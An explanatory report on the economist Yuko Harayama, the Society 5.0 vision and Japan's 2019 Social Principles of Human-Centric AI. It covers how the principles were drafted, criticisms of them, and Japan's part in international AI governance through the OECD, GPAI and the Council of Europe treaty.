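# Yuko Harayama on human-centric AI and Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

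## Who is Yuko Harayama, and what does she mean by a human-centred society?

Yuko Harayama is a Japanese economist and science-policy official. She is best known for helping to start Society 5.0, the Japanese government's vision of a future society in which digital and physical systems work together to serve people's needs. She calls that society human-centred, meaning that planners should start with the lives people want and treat technology as a way to achieve them. In March 2019, the government used the same language in its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a non-binding document on artificial intelligence (AI).

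Harayama was an academic before she worked in government. She studied mathematics in France, then earned doctorates in education (1996) and economics (1997) at the University of Geneva. In an oral history, RIKEN's *Lab management and a career straddling the field and national borders*, she recalls that what kept her in economics was wanting to know why the government had to invest in research and how that spending turned into growth. From 2002 she was a professor in the engineering school of Tohoku University, where she taught engineers how inventions become products that people use. Between 2010 and 2012 she was deputy director of the science, technology and industry directorate at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation in which mostly rich countries compare their policies. In March 2013 she joined the Cabinet Office council that a year later became the Council for Science, Technology and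 Innovation (CSTI). The council is chaired by the prime minister and coordinates research policy across the ministries. She became an executive director of RIKEN, Japan's top research institute, in 2020. Since 2024 she has headed the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. NICT's *Overview of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* describes its origins.

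She left CSTI around early 2018, roughly a year before the Social Principles came out. She started in March 2013 and spent five years at the Cabinet Office, according to her biography in DIJ's *The Future of Society* (2021), the programme of an event at the German Institute for Japanese Studies. Membership lists fit that date. She is still among the council members in CSTI's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議 重要課題専門調査会 委員名簿* (2017), a panel list of 18 May 2017, but is absent from CSTI's *総合科学技術・ｲﾉﾍﾞｰｼｮﾝ会議 評価専門調査会委員名簿* (2018), a list of 21 June 2018.

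### Society 5.0 and the plan of 2016

A 1995 law requires the Japanese government to write a science and technology plan every five years. Society 5.0 first appeared in the fifth plan, for 2016 to 2020. Harayama told The Slovenia Times, in *Society 5.0*, that in 2015 she chaired the committee preparing the plan. She gave the interview in late 2019 or early 2020, judging by her remarks that she had left the government two years earlier and that her former colleagues were working on the plan for 2021 to 2025. Her claim is consistent with CSTI's *第１４回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事録（案）* (2015), the minutes of a meeting on 18 December 2015 where she presented the finished draft to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe after the planning panel had met 15 times. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016.

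The "5.0" in Society 5.0 comes from a short history of mankind that Harayama laid out in a 2017 interview with the engineering company Hitachi, *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*. In Society 1.0, people hunted and gathered alongside nature. In Society 2.0, they farmed, organised themselves and built states, and in Society 3.0 they industrialised and learned mass production. Society 4.0 is the information society, which creates value by linking intangible assets in networks, and Society 5.0 builds on it. In *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target STI Policies for Moving Toward Society 5.0!*, for foreign journalists in July 2016, Harayama (2016) had drawn one value from each of the first four stages, all of which the new society would combine: sustainability from hunting and gathering, inclusiveness from farming, efficiency from industry and "power of intellect"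 from the information age.

The plan defines Society 5.0 more practically, as a "super smart society" that supplies the goods and services people need, when they need them and in the right amount, whatever their age, sex, region or language. It would do this by joining physical space to cyberspace. In the 2016 briefing, Harayama showed eleven systems, including transport, energy, food supply, regional care and disaster reduction, all drawing on shared databases of maps, positions and images, with common data formats and security. A transport service could then use the same map data as a disaster service.

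She played down the technical half of this. When Hitachi asked whether digitalisation was at the centre, she answered that it was a means and that "we humans must remain central actors". The aim was a society that makes people happy and gives them a sense of worth, in the wording of the English version. The Japanese original, Hitachi Hyoron's *Society 5.0がめざすのは，人間中心の新しい社会*, uses the word *ikigai*, the feeling that one's life is worth living. Good service would not be enough for that. She said the reform Japan most needed was "human empowerment", by which she meant people having the ability and the freedom to change things on their own initiative, and being able to fail and try again. In her example, instead of one breadwinner supporting a household, each member of a family would choose how to work and change that choice at different times of life.

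Harayama uses "human-centred" in contrast to "technology-centred", not to put people above the rest of nature. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, she told a reporter in Science|Business' *RIKEN researchers start imagining post COVID future* that humans should not dominate everything in the future, but be "just one part of nature".

### Why start from society

Her argument begins with the earlier plans. She told The Slovenia Times that the planners had to pick out key technologies and then map the next five years. *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, which she wrote with the economist René Carraz after she had left CSTI, reports that the second plan (2001 to 2005) favoured life sciences, information technology, environmental science, and nanotechnology with new materials. The paper covers this history in more detail than her interviews do.

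Picking technologies to support worked while Japan was catching up. Between 1975 and 1985, the government and the big electronics firms put 130 billion yen into a joint chip programme, and the firms came out of it as world leaders. Once Japan reached the technological frontier, it had nobody left to follow. In the 1980s, the government backed a project to build a wholly new kind of computer and end IBM's supremacy. The scientific results were meagre because advances in microprocessors made the project's goals obsolete while it was still running.

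Harayama starts from society partly because officials cannot foresee technology. She told Hitachi that nobody could predict the world five years ahead, so the planners decided to indicate a direction for society instead. She also thinks that what people want changes as their lives improve. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese companies grew by selling better products more cheaply than their European rivals. But past a certain quality of life, she told The Slovenia Times, people ask for social value rather than more technology. She ranks social value as equal to economic value or above it.

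The argument from foresight is better supported than the argument from comfort. Japan's own failed project is evidence for it, whereas Harayama offers no survey or other data to show that people have had enough technology. The claim about comfort also describes an average. She told Hitachi that inequality had undeniably grown, so presumably not everyone in Japan had reached the level of comfort it assumes. But the argument from foresight also has a gap. Harayama's slides of 28 January 2017, *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* (Harayama, 2017), describe social values as something people once simply received but must now rebuild. If values are changing too, a picture of the desired society can become outdated, just as a list of technologies can.

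Both reasons lead her to conclude that planners should first picture the future society as a whole and then identify the technologies it needs. The break with the past was less sharp than her phrase "Not anymore technology first!" suggests. Carraz and Harayama date the change to the fourth plan (2011 to 2015), which already organised research around problems such as recovery from the 2011 earthquake. The fifth plan added a picture of the whole society.

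Harayama described Society 5.0 to Hitachi as a concept to develop alongside citizens, especially women, the young and the elderly, whose role in innovation had so far gone unseen. She doubted that the state could create, by decree, places where people with initiative can work to change society. The Japanese word she used, *oshikise*, originally meant the livery a master gives his servants. She added that people given a comfortable box will not climb out of it. By the time of the Slovenian interview, she had broadened the point, saying that the whole concept depended less on the government than on society accepting it.

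### Cars for the old, data for the young

Two examples in the Slovenian interview show how a social aim might guide the choice of technology. The first is ageing. The share of Japan's population over 65 is rising fast, and Harayama objects to treating older people as a burden. She argues that people who stay active are less likely to develop dementia, and that the best way to keep them active is to get them out of the house. The aim is therefore for older people to go where they want, safely and with support, which leads her to the self-driving car.

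That aim does affect the design, since a car for someone with failing judgement in a thinly populated district has to meet different needs from a car for a commuter who wants to read. But self-driving cars aren't the only way to achieve it. In the January slides, Harayama listed driver assistance, which would prevent accidents, and car-sharing and ride-sharing, which would restore mobility to older and rural people and help revive their communities. Ride-sharing could do much of this with existing cars. Part of the case for self-driving cars in the interview is economic, since they also yield new technology and new business. At the December 2015 meeting, the minister for science policy mentioned automated driving among the priorities the council had already chosen that September, before it approved the plan. It is therefore hard to tell whether the aim led to the choice of technology or was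 used to justify it afterwards.

Farming is the more convincing case. Young people are leaving the countryside for the big cities, the average age of farmers is very high, and Harayama considers this unsustainable. She wants farming to be a business that young people would choose to run. Weather records, crop-growth data, market conditions and information on what people like to eat would help farms produce what consumers want when they want it. She also mentions biotechnology.

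The choice of technology depends on the aim. If the aim were only to replace missing workers, the obvious purchase would be machinery. In her January slides, Harayama grouped farming with care work and construction as heavy labour in demand, and presented AI as automation. When the aim is to recruit young people, data for running a business becomes more important. She gives no evidence on whether better data would keep them in farming.

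In both cases the remedy was always going to be a technology, rather than something like a bus subsidy for rural isolation, because the question came up inside a science plan. In an editorial on work and income, *「Society 5.0における人々の労働と所得」を考える*, Harayama (2017) acknowledged that Society 5.0 needs changes to social institutions as well as investment in science. But she said the institutions should change so that new technologies can be used to their full potential. Here society adapts to technology, whereas she usually argues that technology should adapt to society.

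### Who decides, and what growth is for

Harayama's own account suggests that citizens had a small part in writing the plan. Carraz and Harayama describe brainstorming among CSTI's executive members, a review of twenty years of earlier plans, and a comparison with other countries. When she presented the draft in December 2015, she called it a plan with "participation by all", but she meant participation in carrying it out.

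Industry was much closer to the drafting. Kazuo Kyuma, another executive member, told the same meeting that the plan was distinctive because industry had helped to build it. Takashi Onishi, then president of the Science Council of Japan, had counted the word "company" 143 times in about 50 pages, compared with about 80 times in the four previous plans combined. Onishi took this as a sign of how much weight the plan gave to business, though a word count is crude evidence.

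"Acceptance" here can mean either that people help to decide or that somebody has persuaded them. Abe used the second meaning when he closed the December meeting. He said that technology enriches lives only once people accept it, and asked the minister to explain the plan's future clearly at home and abroad. When The Slovenia Times asked Harayama how the concept was faring, she too stressed acceptance by society as a whole, and gave large companies and start-ups as examples.

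Harayama answers the question of who decides by saying that Society 5.0 is deliberately unfinished. For Hitachi, she compared it to the "national innovation system", the idea that companies, universities and government produce innovation by interacting. That idea was loosely defined when it entered OECD discussions in the 1990s, and it took shape over years of argument. She thinks Society 5.0 should develop in the same way, with more people taking part. But she and Carraz wrote that making room for ideas from below had "proven to be a big challenge". On the last of her January slides, she asked whether government-led design has reached its limits, who the main actors should be, and how to reconcile plans with the people on the ground. For AI, there was at least a procedure for gathering views, because the advisory board she chaired on AI and human society invited comments online and planned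 workshops. This still leaves officials without a way to decide when citizens want different things.

The other difficulty is that Society 5.0 was also meant to produce economic growth. Harayama's July 2016 briefing had the government's target of a 600 trillion yen economy in its title, and she presented Society 5.0 as part of the strategy for reaching it. A later slide reads "People as the core". She told Hitachi that strengthening industrial competitiveness was urgent because productivity was low and the workforce was shrinking. In 2017 the Cabinet went further and called Society 5.0 the key to escaping long-term stagnation.

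Harayama had seen this tension while the plan was in preparation, when she asked in the title of an article in *Innovation in Japan Today* whether innovation drives economic growth or transforms society (Harayama, 2015). In the article, she quoted a passage saying that growth from innovation gives governments "head room" to deal with social problems. On this view, growth pays for the social aims, and the social aims in turn open new markets, such as cars for older people. She and Carraz wrote that Japan must become an innovation-friendly society that aims for more than growth.

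This is plausible when the two goals are compatible. When they conflict, she says in her texts only that social value is equally important or more so. The plan's targets, as she described them to the council, concerned young and female researchers, basic research, cooperation between universities and industry, and government research spending of 1% of GDP, or about 26 trillion yen over five years. None of these targets measures whether, for example, an older villager can get around more easily. Carraz and Harayama concede that a digital economy may bring job-destroying innovation and "dystopian technological changes". They ask everyone involved in innovation to take social responsibility for these, which in practice leaves much of the balancing of the two goals to the companies and ministries that build the systems.

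## What do Japan's Social Principles say, and what do they owe to her work?

Between 2017 and 2019, the Japanese government received advice on how to build and use AI from an advisory board that Harayama chaired, and then from the council that wrote the Social Principles. The council's published member list does not include her. The two texts share many concerns, but there is little direct evidence that the council took those concerns from her board.

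### Nine cases and six kinds of question

Harayama's board worked from cases in four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services (such as medicine and finance) and conversation. Its members described what AI might soon do in each field, asked what problems would follow, and looked for problems that came up in several fields. CSTI's Japanese edition of the report, dated 24 March 2017, has a diagram of these steps. The Cabinet Office's English table of the results covers nine cases under six headings: ethical, legal, economic, educational, social, and research and development.

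One example is ride-sharing, which Harayama had also listed in her January 2017 slides. In the board's version, software plans the route of a shared taxi or bus around several passengers' destinations. The ethical question was whether a passenger's disability or urgency should count as well as the fare. The legal questions were how to protect fellow passengers' personal information and whether transport law needed revising. The economic questions were whether taxi drivers would lose work and who would pay for insurance. The social danger was that older people, who were supposed to benefit most, could end up worse off. Those without smartphones might be unable to book a ride, while ordinary taxis became more expensive as they lost customers.

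Under education, the board considered what people would still need to know once AI did part of their job. For instance, a bank employee who uses an automated credit check should still be able to judge a loan. The research heading covered technical remedies, such as ways to explain a system's calculations and return control to a human in an emergency.

The board left most of its questions open. It did not decide who should pay for a wrong diagnosis by AI, but it suggested clearer liability rules, with insurance for uncertain cases. It also wanted people to weigh the risks of not using AI, since most traffic accidents come from human error.

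### Three values and seven principles

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has three layers. The top layer consists of three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool without depending on it too much or letting it control their behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means that AI should produce new businesses and solutions that reduce social disparities and help with problems such as climate change.

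The middle layer is the AI-Ready Society, a society that has adapted itself to using AI. The council listed five areas that would have to change:

- People need to understand what AI does well and badly, including how bias gets into data.
- Social systems such as health care, transport and energy need flexible designs and a common data infrastructure.
- Industry needs fair competition, flexible work and investment in start-ups.
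- Researchers, companies and the public need data and a safe environment in which to develop and test AI.
- Governance needs regular updating, with a hearing for people who struggle to make themselves heard.

The seven principles come last, and the first of them, the human-centric principle, has six main parts. Its firmest clause is that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights guaranteed by the Constitution and international standards. AI should also widen people's abilities, both by assisting them and by taking over some of their labour. In softer wording, the council called it "desirable" to introduce education and other mechanisms so that people neither rely on AI too much nor misuse it to manipulate other people's decisions.

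The clause on human decision requires people to judge for themselves how to use AI, but not to approve each result. The clause on responsibility covers everyone who develops, supplies or uses a system, "depending on the nature of the problem". A patient given a wrong diagnosis could not tell from this whether to hold the hospital or the software company responsible, so the 2017 board's question was still unanswered. Under the clause on access, systems should be easy to use so that people with little information or technology are not left behind.

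The council considered a stronger rule on human decision-making at its last session, on 28 February 2019. JEITA, the electronics industry association, had suggested allowing for people to intervene, depending on how mature the technology was and how much it affected society. An official pointed out that the European Union's draft guidelines contained a similar idea, such as a stop button. According to CSTI's minutes, the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, objected that if a system had proved better than people, bringing a person back in could lower its quality and lead to deaths. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher, gave the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which machines often handle better than people. The council went back to its original wording.

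Kitano's argument is strong where someone has measured both the machine and the human. It is weaker for new systems with no such record, and JEITA's wording would have allowed for this difference. Under the current wording, a system that no one can overrule can still satisfy the human-centric principle.

The other six principles are less about the individual's relation to a machine:

- **Education and literacy:** everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age. Developers should study ethics and social science too.
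- **Privacy:** people should have a real part in managing their personal data, with more protection for sensitive matters such as medical history.
- **Security:** AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks, so society should study the risks and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI.
- **Fair competition:** dominant companies and countries must not use their position to collect data unfairly.
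- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI should not discriminate without justification, and people should get explanations suited to the case, including when AI is in use and where its data comes from.
- **Innovation:** universities, companies and governments should cooperate across borders, and the government should remove regulations that get in the way.

The last of these is closer to industrial policy than to ethics. Officials said at the final session that the European draft had no principle on innovation or fair competition, and suggested promoting both as Japan's contribution.

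### Who wrote them

The drafting council first met on 8 May 2018, a few months after Harayama left CSTI. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory, represented the business federation Keidanren. The published list has 25 people, including academics, a lawyer, a doctor and people from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan. According to CSTI's record, the eighth session took place on 13 December 2018. The government then moved the council under a committee of ministers so that the result could become the view of the whole government.

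The council knew about Harayama's board. In the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the first session, an official summarises the 2017 report as one of five Japanese efforts. But under its terms of reference, the council was to draw on three other texts: draft guidelines for AI developers from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and Keidanren's principles for using AI. Sudoh also chaired the ministry's group, whose draft already included a human-centred society among its aims.

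The key phrases have other sources too. The official traced "human-centric AI", the phrase in the council's name, to a September 2017 declaration by G7 ministers. Kitano brought "AI-Ready" from Keidanren's task force, where members were discussing an "AI-Ready Japan".

James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) gives more weight to the ministry. Wright considers the Social Principles essentially a merger of the ministry's guidelines for developers and its guidelines for users. A council member told him that the drafters compared and combined existing international texts.

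The contents of the two documents can be compared directly:

| Subject | Harayama's board, 2017 | Social Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI may steer feelings, beliefs and behaviour unnoticed | Education and other measures against manipulating people's decisions |
| Unequal access | An "AI divide" in skills and money | Easy-to-use systems and equal education |
| Personal data | People choose how much to share | People help to manage their own data |
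| Market power | A few companies may monopolise markets | No unfair use of dominance by companies or countries |
| Types of AI | Support a variety, for robustness and safety | Do not depend on one or a few |
| Refusing AI | Consider protecting the freedom not to use it | No matching clause |

Most of this overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, because privacy, discrimination and unequal access were common topics in AI discussions at the time. The point about variety is more distinctive, so it is more likely to have been borrowed, though the council could have reached it independently. The AI-Ready Society, the appeal to constitutional rights and the warning about dominant countries are new in 2019.

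Harayama's board asked whether older people should have to use self-driving cars for safety and efficiency, or be free to keep driving. It noted that society cannot force people to use AI. The 2019 text has people decide how to use AI but doesn't address whether they may decline to use it. On this point, the 2017 report is closer to Harayama's idea of empowerment.

Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, studied the drafting by applying quantitative text analysis, which finds patterns in the words of a large body of text, to the minutes of the eight sessions held in 2018. The aim was to trace the topics of each session. Such a study can follow how the discussion developed, but it cannot establish where the members got their ideas before May 2018.

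Harayama's clearest contribution to the Social Principles is Society 5.0. She had chaired the committee that prepared the plan behind it, and the council defined Society 5.0 at the start of the document and presented AI as a way to achieve it. The evidence linking her to the individual principles is chronology, shared content and the summary of her board's report at the first session.

### What industry wanted changed

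The government published a draft at the end of 2018. Between 15 January and 14 February 2019 it received 115 comments, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. Several criticised the definition of AI as too broad. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), written for the council's first session, the deep-learning company Preferred Networks had already asked the council to specify which systems it was discussing. Its representative gave the example of Facebook's possible influence on the American presidential election, asking whether the problem was AI or the fact that so many information systems were now connected.

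The council kept the broad definition, which covers "highly complex information systems in general". Hiroshi Nakagawa, a member from RIKEN, recalled that an earlier version had focused on systems that learn from outside data. Members had worried that this definition would exclude programs like AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. A broad definition is also less likely to go out of date. But almost any large computer system might fall under the principles, so a company cannot easily tell what they add to its existing duties.

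Companies won some changes. One argued that software recommending novels need not be as accurate as software predicting who will default on a loan, and the council added wording that ties the care of personal data to its importance and sensitivity. Fujitsu and the software industry group BSA thought the demand for explanations was too prescriptive, and in the final text, explanations depend on the application and the situation. But council members refused to soften the warning that AI cannot always handle rare events. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, feared that people would otherwise trust systems more than their performance justified.

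### Should people be at the centre?

Haruo Takeda, Hitachi's corporate chief engineer and a council member, raised a more basic objection in December 2018 at a UNESCO forum on AI in Africa. He said that some people blame the idea of human-centredness for the damage humans have done to the environment. He preferred "human-oriented", meaning a society for all human beings, especially future ones. Takeda (武田) reproduced the speech for his colleagues in *AI フォーラムで武田から発信した AI 社会原則* and listed Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* and the idea of the Anthropocene, an age in which humans dominate the planet, among its sources.

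He was not rejecting the council's work. A month earlier, he had proposed raising human-centredness above the other principles and grouping the rest under education, fair competition and creativity. He also admitted to the council that he meant the line partly to catch the audience's attention.

The best reply is that Harayama does not use "human-centred" to mean humans above nature, and that the council made sustainability one of its three values. This answers the objection to the word better than the objection to the policy, because the council treated the environment mainly as a problem for AI to help solve and set no limit on the energy or materials that AI itself consumes. Takeda's alternative has a similar weakness. It includes future generations, but the environment still matters for the sake of people.

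### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright's criticism, published in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, is the most severe. He calls Japan's national programme "ethics-washing", meaning the use of ethical language to look responsible while avoiding real constraints. He analysed official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three experts who helped write the principles. He mainly objects that the texts offer broad values with little detail, few definitions and no enforcement.

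Wright also objects to the method behind the Social Principles, ELSI, which is the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications. In his view, Japanese officials use it to ease the adoption of technologies they have already decided to promote. The 2017 board used the same method, so his criticism also applies to Harayama's work. Wright adds that talk of a future utopia distracts from present discrimination. He cites a calculation by Arisa Ema, a member of the drafting council, that women made up only 13.8% of those who created the Social Principles.

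One of his interviewees described a proposal to ban the military development or use of AI, in line with the pacifist Article 9 of the Constitution. Other members hesitated, and the council dropped it to keep international agreement possible. The Cabinet Office minutes support part of this account. At the first session, Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan suggested prohibiting military uses in principle, on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace.

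The same minutes support Wright's claim that competitiveness was a major motive. Yutaka Matsuo, a leading deep-learning researcher, said there was no point in having principles unless Japan won in industry. Kitano compared the country to a football team losing 5–0 away from home. Hori disagreed and thought the council should ask what was good for humanity. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher, made a case for legislation, warning that leaving a technology unregulated can lead to much harsher rules after an accident, as had happened with drones.

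Parts of the charge are overstated. Harayama's board did discuss immediate harms, including credit scoring, discrimination on health grounds and the cost of taxis for people who cannot use an app. The council also openly presented its principles as a non-binding basis for later rules, so it is harder to accuse the council of passing them off as regulation. Three interviews are also limited evidence of a whole government's motives.

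The lack of enforcement is harder to answer. More than two years after adopting the principles, the government was still deciding how to apply them. According to a summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the government promised in its 2021 AI strategy only to consider regulations, standards, guidelines and audits to put the principles into practice. It wanted these measures to strengthen industrial competitiveness as well as public acceptance of AI. The work did continue, and the council was still meeting in December 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心の AI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022).

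## How does she connect the Japanese approach to international norms?

The council that wrote the Social Principles asked Japan to share them with other countries and to lead international discussions, with the aim of building AI-Ready Societies worldwide. Harayama, by contrast, treats human-centred AI as something that governments have already agreed on through the OECD, and she works on putting it into practice through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

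### From the Social Principles to the OECD

The Cabinet Office text leaves detailed rules for developers and companies to later work. Many countries and firms were already discussing such rules, so the council wanted to reach an international consensus quickly and share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". That phrase applies only to these rules, and elsewhere the council accepted that governance might need laws as well as action by industry.

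A broad consensus formed within months, as the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019 and the G20, under Japan's presidency, adopted AI principles drawn from it in June. *Report 2022* (2022), by the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert group at Japan's communications ministry, begins its account of this history with a meeting of G7 ministers that Japan hosted in Takamatsu in April 2016.

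The OECD's five principles for AI systems cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. All of these appear in some form in the Social Principles. Both texts also ask governments to support research, train people and cooperate across borders, and neither is legally binding. The Japanese council said more about power, for example by warning about dominant countries.

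The best evidence of a link between the Japanese and OECD principles is that two people worked on both. Sudoh, who chaired the Japanese council, and Susumu Hirano, another member, represented Japan on the expert group that did the preparatory work for the OECD's principles. Harayama is not among the more than fifty people on the OECD's list of that group. The overlap shows that the two groups were in contact, but not which borrowed from the other. Ideas could have moved in either direction, since the Japanese council also drew on texts from abroad.

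In her preface to the GPAI Future of Work Japan team's *Future of Work Survey Report 2022 in Japan* (2023), Harayama wrote that the OECD had made "human-centered" the main focus of its principles before generative AI arrived, and that the G7 then helped to launch GPAI to close the gap between theory and practice. She did not mention the Social Principles.

### Why she wants countries to coordinate

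Harayama argued for common rules on 6 February 2025, in a public dialogue with Hiroki Habuka, a law and policy researcher at Kyoto University. Habuka said that AI's effects cross borders, so no country can deal with it alone. Harayama replied that if each country introduces different regulations, business and research will suffer. She wanted governments to coordinate their policies and presented GPAI as a place to do so with companies and researchers. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Keynote Dialogue at the Generative AI Symposium* (2025) records the argument in a few sentences, without examples or estimates of the harm.

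A company selling the same recruitment software in several countries might have to test and document it separately for each. A workshop that Harayama's centre held in Tokyo in May 2025 gives some support to this concern. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* reports that one group there concluded that practitioners struggle to work out where governance frameworks agree and where they conflict. But most of the frameworks the group listed were voluntary, including the OECD principles and the risk management framework of the US standards institute, NIST. Different national laws are therefore only part of the problem, and more voluntary texts could make it worse.

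Her argument also leaves open how strict the common rules should be. If every government has to agree, the most reluctant one can weaken them. Harayama helped document a possible case of this in *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the AI convention then being negotiated at the Council of Europe. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and Japan is an observer. In January 2023, the draft treaty explicitly covered public bodies and private companies. By July, the wording let each country interpret the scope according to its own legal system, so some might apply the treaty to companies and others might not. Japan, the United States and other observers had stressed compromise so that many countries could join.

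Alignment can also raise standards. Ema and colleagues recall that Japan set up a data protection authority that met the EU's expectations, although no treaty required it. In return, Japan got an "adequacy decision", the EU's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there easily. Unlike the EU, GPAI has no strict law and no benefit to offer, so coordination through it alone gives a reluctant government little reason to do more.

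### A binding treaty and a voluntary code

The paper on the convention, which Harayama wrote with five others, is also the closest she comes to commenting on binding rules. Two of her co-authors, Ema and Nakagawa, had been on the Social Principles council. The six did not object to the treaty's binding force. They urged Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, to negotiate actively and to treat the treaty as a way to spread AI rules based on shared G7 values.

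The treaty is a framework convention, which binds countries to certain aims but mostly lets them choose the means. The authors still expected it to be awkward for Japan, which had relied on guidelines for AI in general and had few relevant laws. The draft allowed exceptions for purposes such as public safety only where domestic or international law "already" permitted them, so a country that had only guidelines might have to pass a law before it could use an exception. The authors advised Japan to find out whether guidelines counted as part of a "domestic legal framework" and, if they did not, to seek different wording and, if necessary, argue for deleting "already".

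They were less flexible about supervision. The draft required each country to have an independent body with enough powers and expertise to check that the country was meeting its obligations. They called this a condition of joining and told the government to start planning at once. They suggested that an existing agency could do the job, with courts hearing appeals. This goes well beyond the consensus that the drafters of the Social Principles had in mind in 2019, and it suggests that Harayama, though she prefers coordination, does not always prefer voluntary rules.

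The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, according to its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Japan signed on 11 February 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Japan signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records, five days after Harayama's dialogue with Habuka. Signing a treaty does not by itself bind a country to it, and the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that no state had yet ratified this one.

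In June 2025 the communications ministry gave Harayama an award for strengthening Japan's international presence. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Dr. HARAYAMA Yuko Receives MIC Minister’s Award* (2025) mentions that she took part in discussions of the convention and of UNESCO's AI ethics principles, but gives no detail. About 300 participants took part in the 2021 UNESCO negotiations, and Japan helped pay for the second session, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The funding is evidence of the Japanese government's support, but not of what Harayama contributed.

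Japan's main initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process, is voluntary. The G7 began it in 2023, and that October its leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7 meant developers to follow these while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules. Such a code can still be useful after countries legislate, because it gives them common terms and a list of practices that their laws can refer to, but it cannot give a person harmed by AI a right to compensation. The academic article *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* proposes adding a common vocabulary, harmonised standards and ways for people to seek redress. Ways to seek redress would be hard to provide without law.

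Japan enacted an AI law in May 2025 and drew up a basic plan under it that December. By June 2026 the government was already revising the plan, partly because of the risk of cyberattacks using advanced models, and proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. But Japan remains selective about international commitments. At a meeting in France in November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

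### Asking people at work

GPAI began in June 2020 with Japan as a founding member. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Harayama co-chaired the Future of Work group in 2020 and 2021 and then helped run a Japanese project in which students interview organisations that use AI. The project is her most direct attempt to bring the experience of people affected by AI into international discussions.

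The students choose the organisations, arrange the interviews, pick questions from a common list and add their own. The 2024 list covers which AI tools managers told workers to use, which tools workers chose for themselves, how workers feel about the tools and what happens when the AI makes a mistake. For the 2022 survey, 45 students from four universities studied 45 uses of AI in 18 industries. Twenty of these uses were "digital coworkers", systems that give people information to help them decide. Ten were "servant proxies", which replace people's mental work in services.

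One of the 2022 cases was software that drafts care plans for people who need nursing care. It helped care managers who were new or worked alone and had nobody to check their decisions. But self-employed managers, who needed it most, could not afford it. Its training data also came from cities, where services are close together, so some of its suggestions did not suit thinly populated areas. Another case was software that insurers use to judge companies from information on the web. Small firms with little online presence could look risky and have trouble getting insurance. Under the Social Principles, developers should not leave people behind, and the problems described in these interviews are specific ways in which people are left behind.

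The GPAI Future of Work Japan team's *Future of Work Survey Report 2024 in Japan* (2025) covers 34 cases in 11 industries, studied by 37 students. Japan is so short of workers that employers tended to move regular staff to other jobs when AI took over their tasks, sometimes to overworked departments. Translators did worse, because many customers could not tell human work from machine translation or thought the machine translation was good enough. Translators increasingly checked its output for mistakes, and Masayo Fujimoto, a sociologist at Doshisha University who supervised some of the students, described them as becoming guards of the AI. Freelancers, who have no employer to reassign them, were losing work.

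How far this counts as asking the people affected depends on who was interviewed. In two of the three sample cases in the 2024 report, students spoke to people responsible for introducing AI: the head of a company's generative AI division and a local government's digital specialists. In the third, they spoke to a creative director in advertising who uses AI. Ema, who managed the project, suggested in Tokyo College's *GPAI Future of Work* (2025) that students may be drawn to the kinds of AI that are often in the news. Some students also found the shared questions too abstract and had trouble getting figures from companies. The surveys are therefore good for finding problems but cannot measure how common they are. The team passes its cases to GPAI as material for discussion, so the interviewees can inform the experts but do not make decisions.

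### The Tokyo centre

Harayama's current post came out of the Hiroshima AI Process. When the G7 leaders welcomed the code of conduct, they also asked their ministers to work on more projects with GPAI. Japan then proposed a centre in Tokyo, alongside those in Paris and Montreal, to support research on implementing the code and to gather evidence for policy on generative AI. GPAI's ministers approved it in December 2023, and it opened on 1 July 2024 at NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, with Harayama as secretary general. That same month, GPAI's members agreed to an integrated partnership with the OECD. Some projects now need the agreement of the whole membership, while the centres can lead smaller ones themselves.

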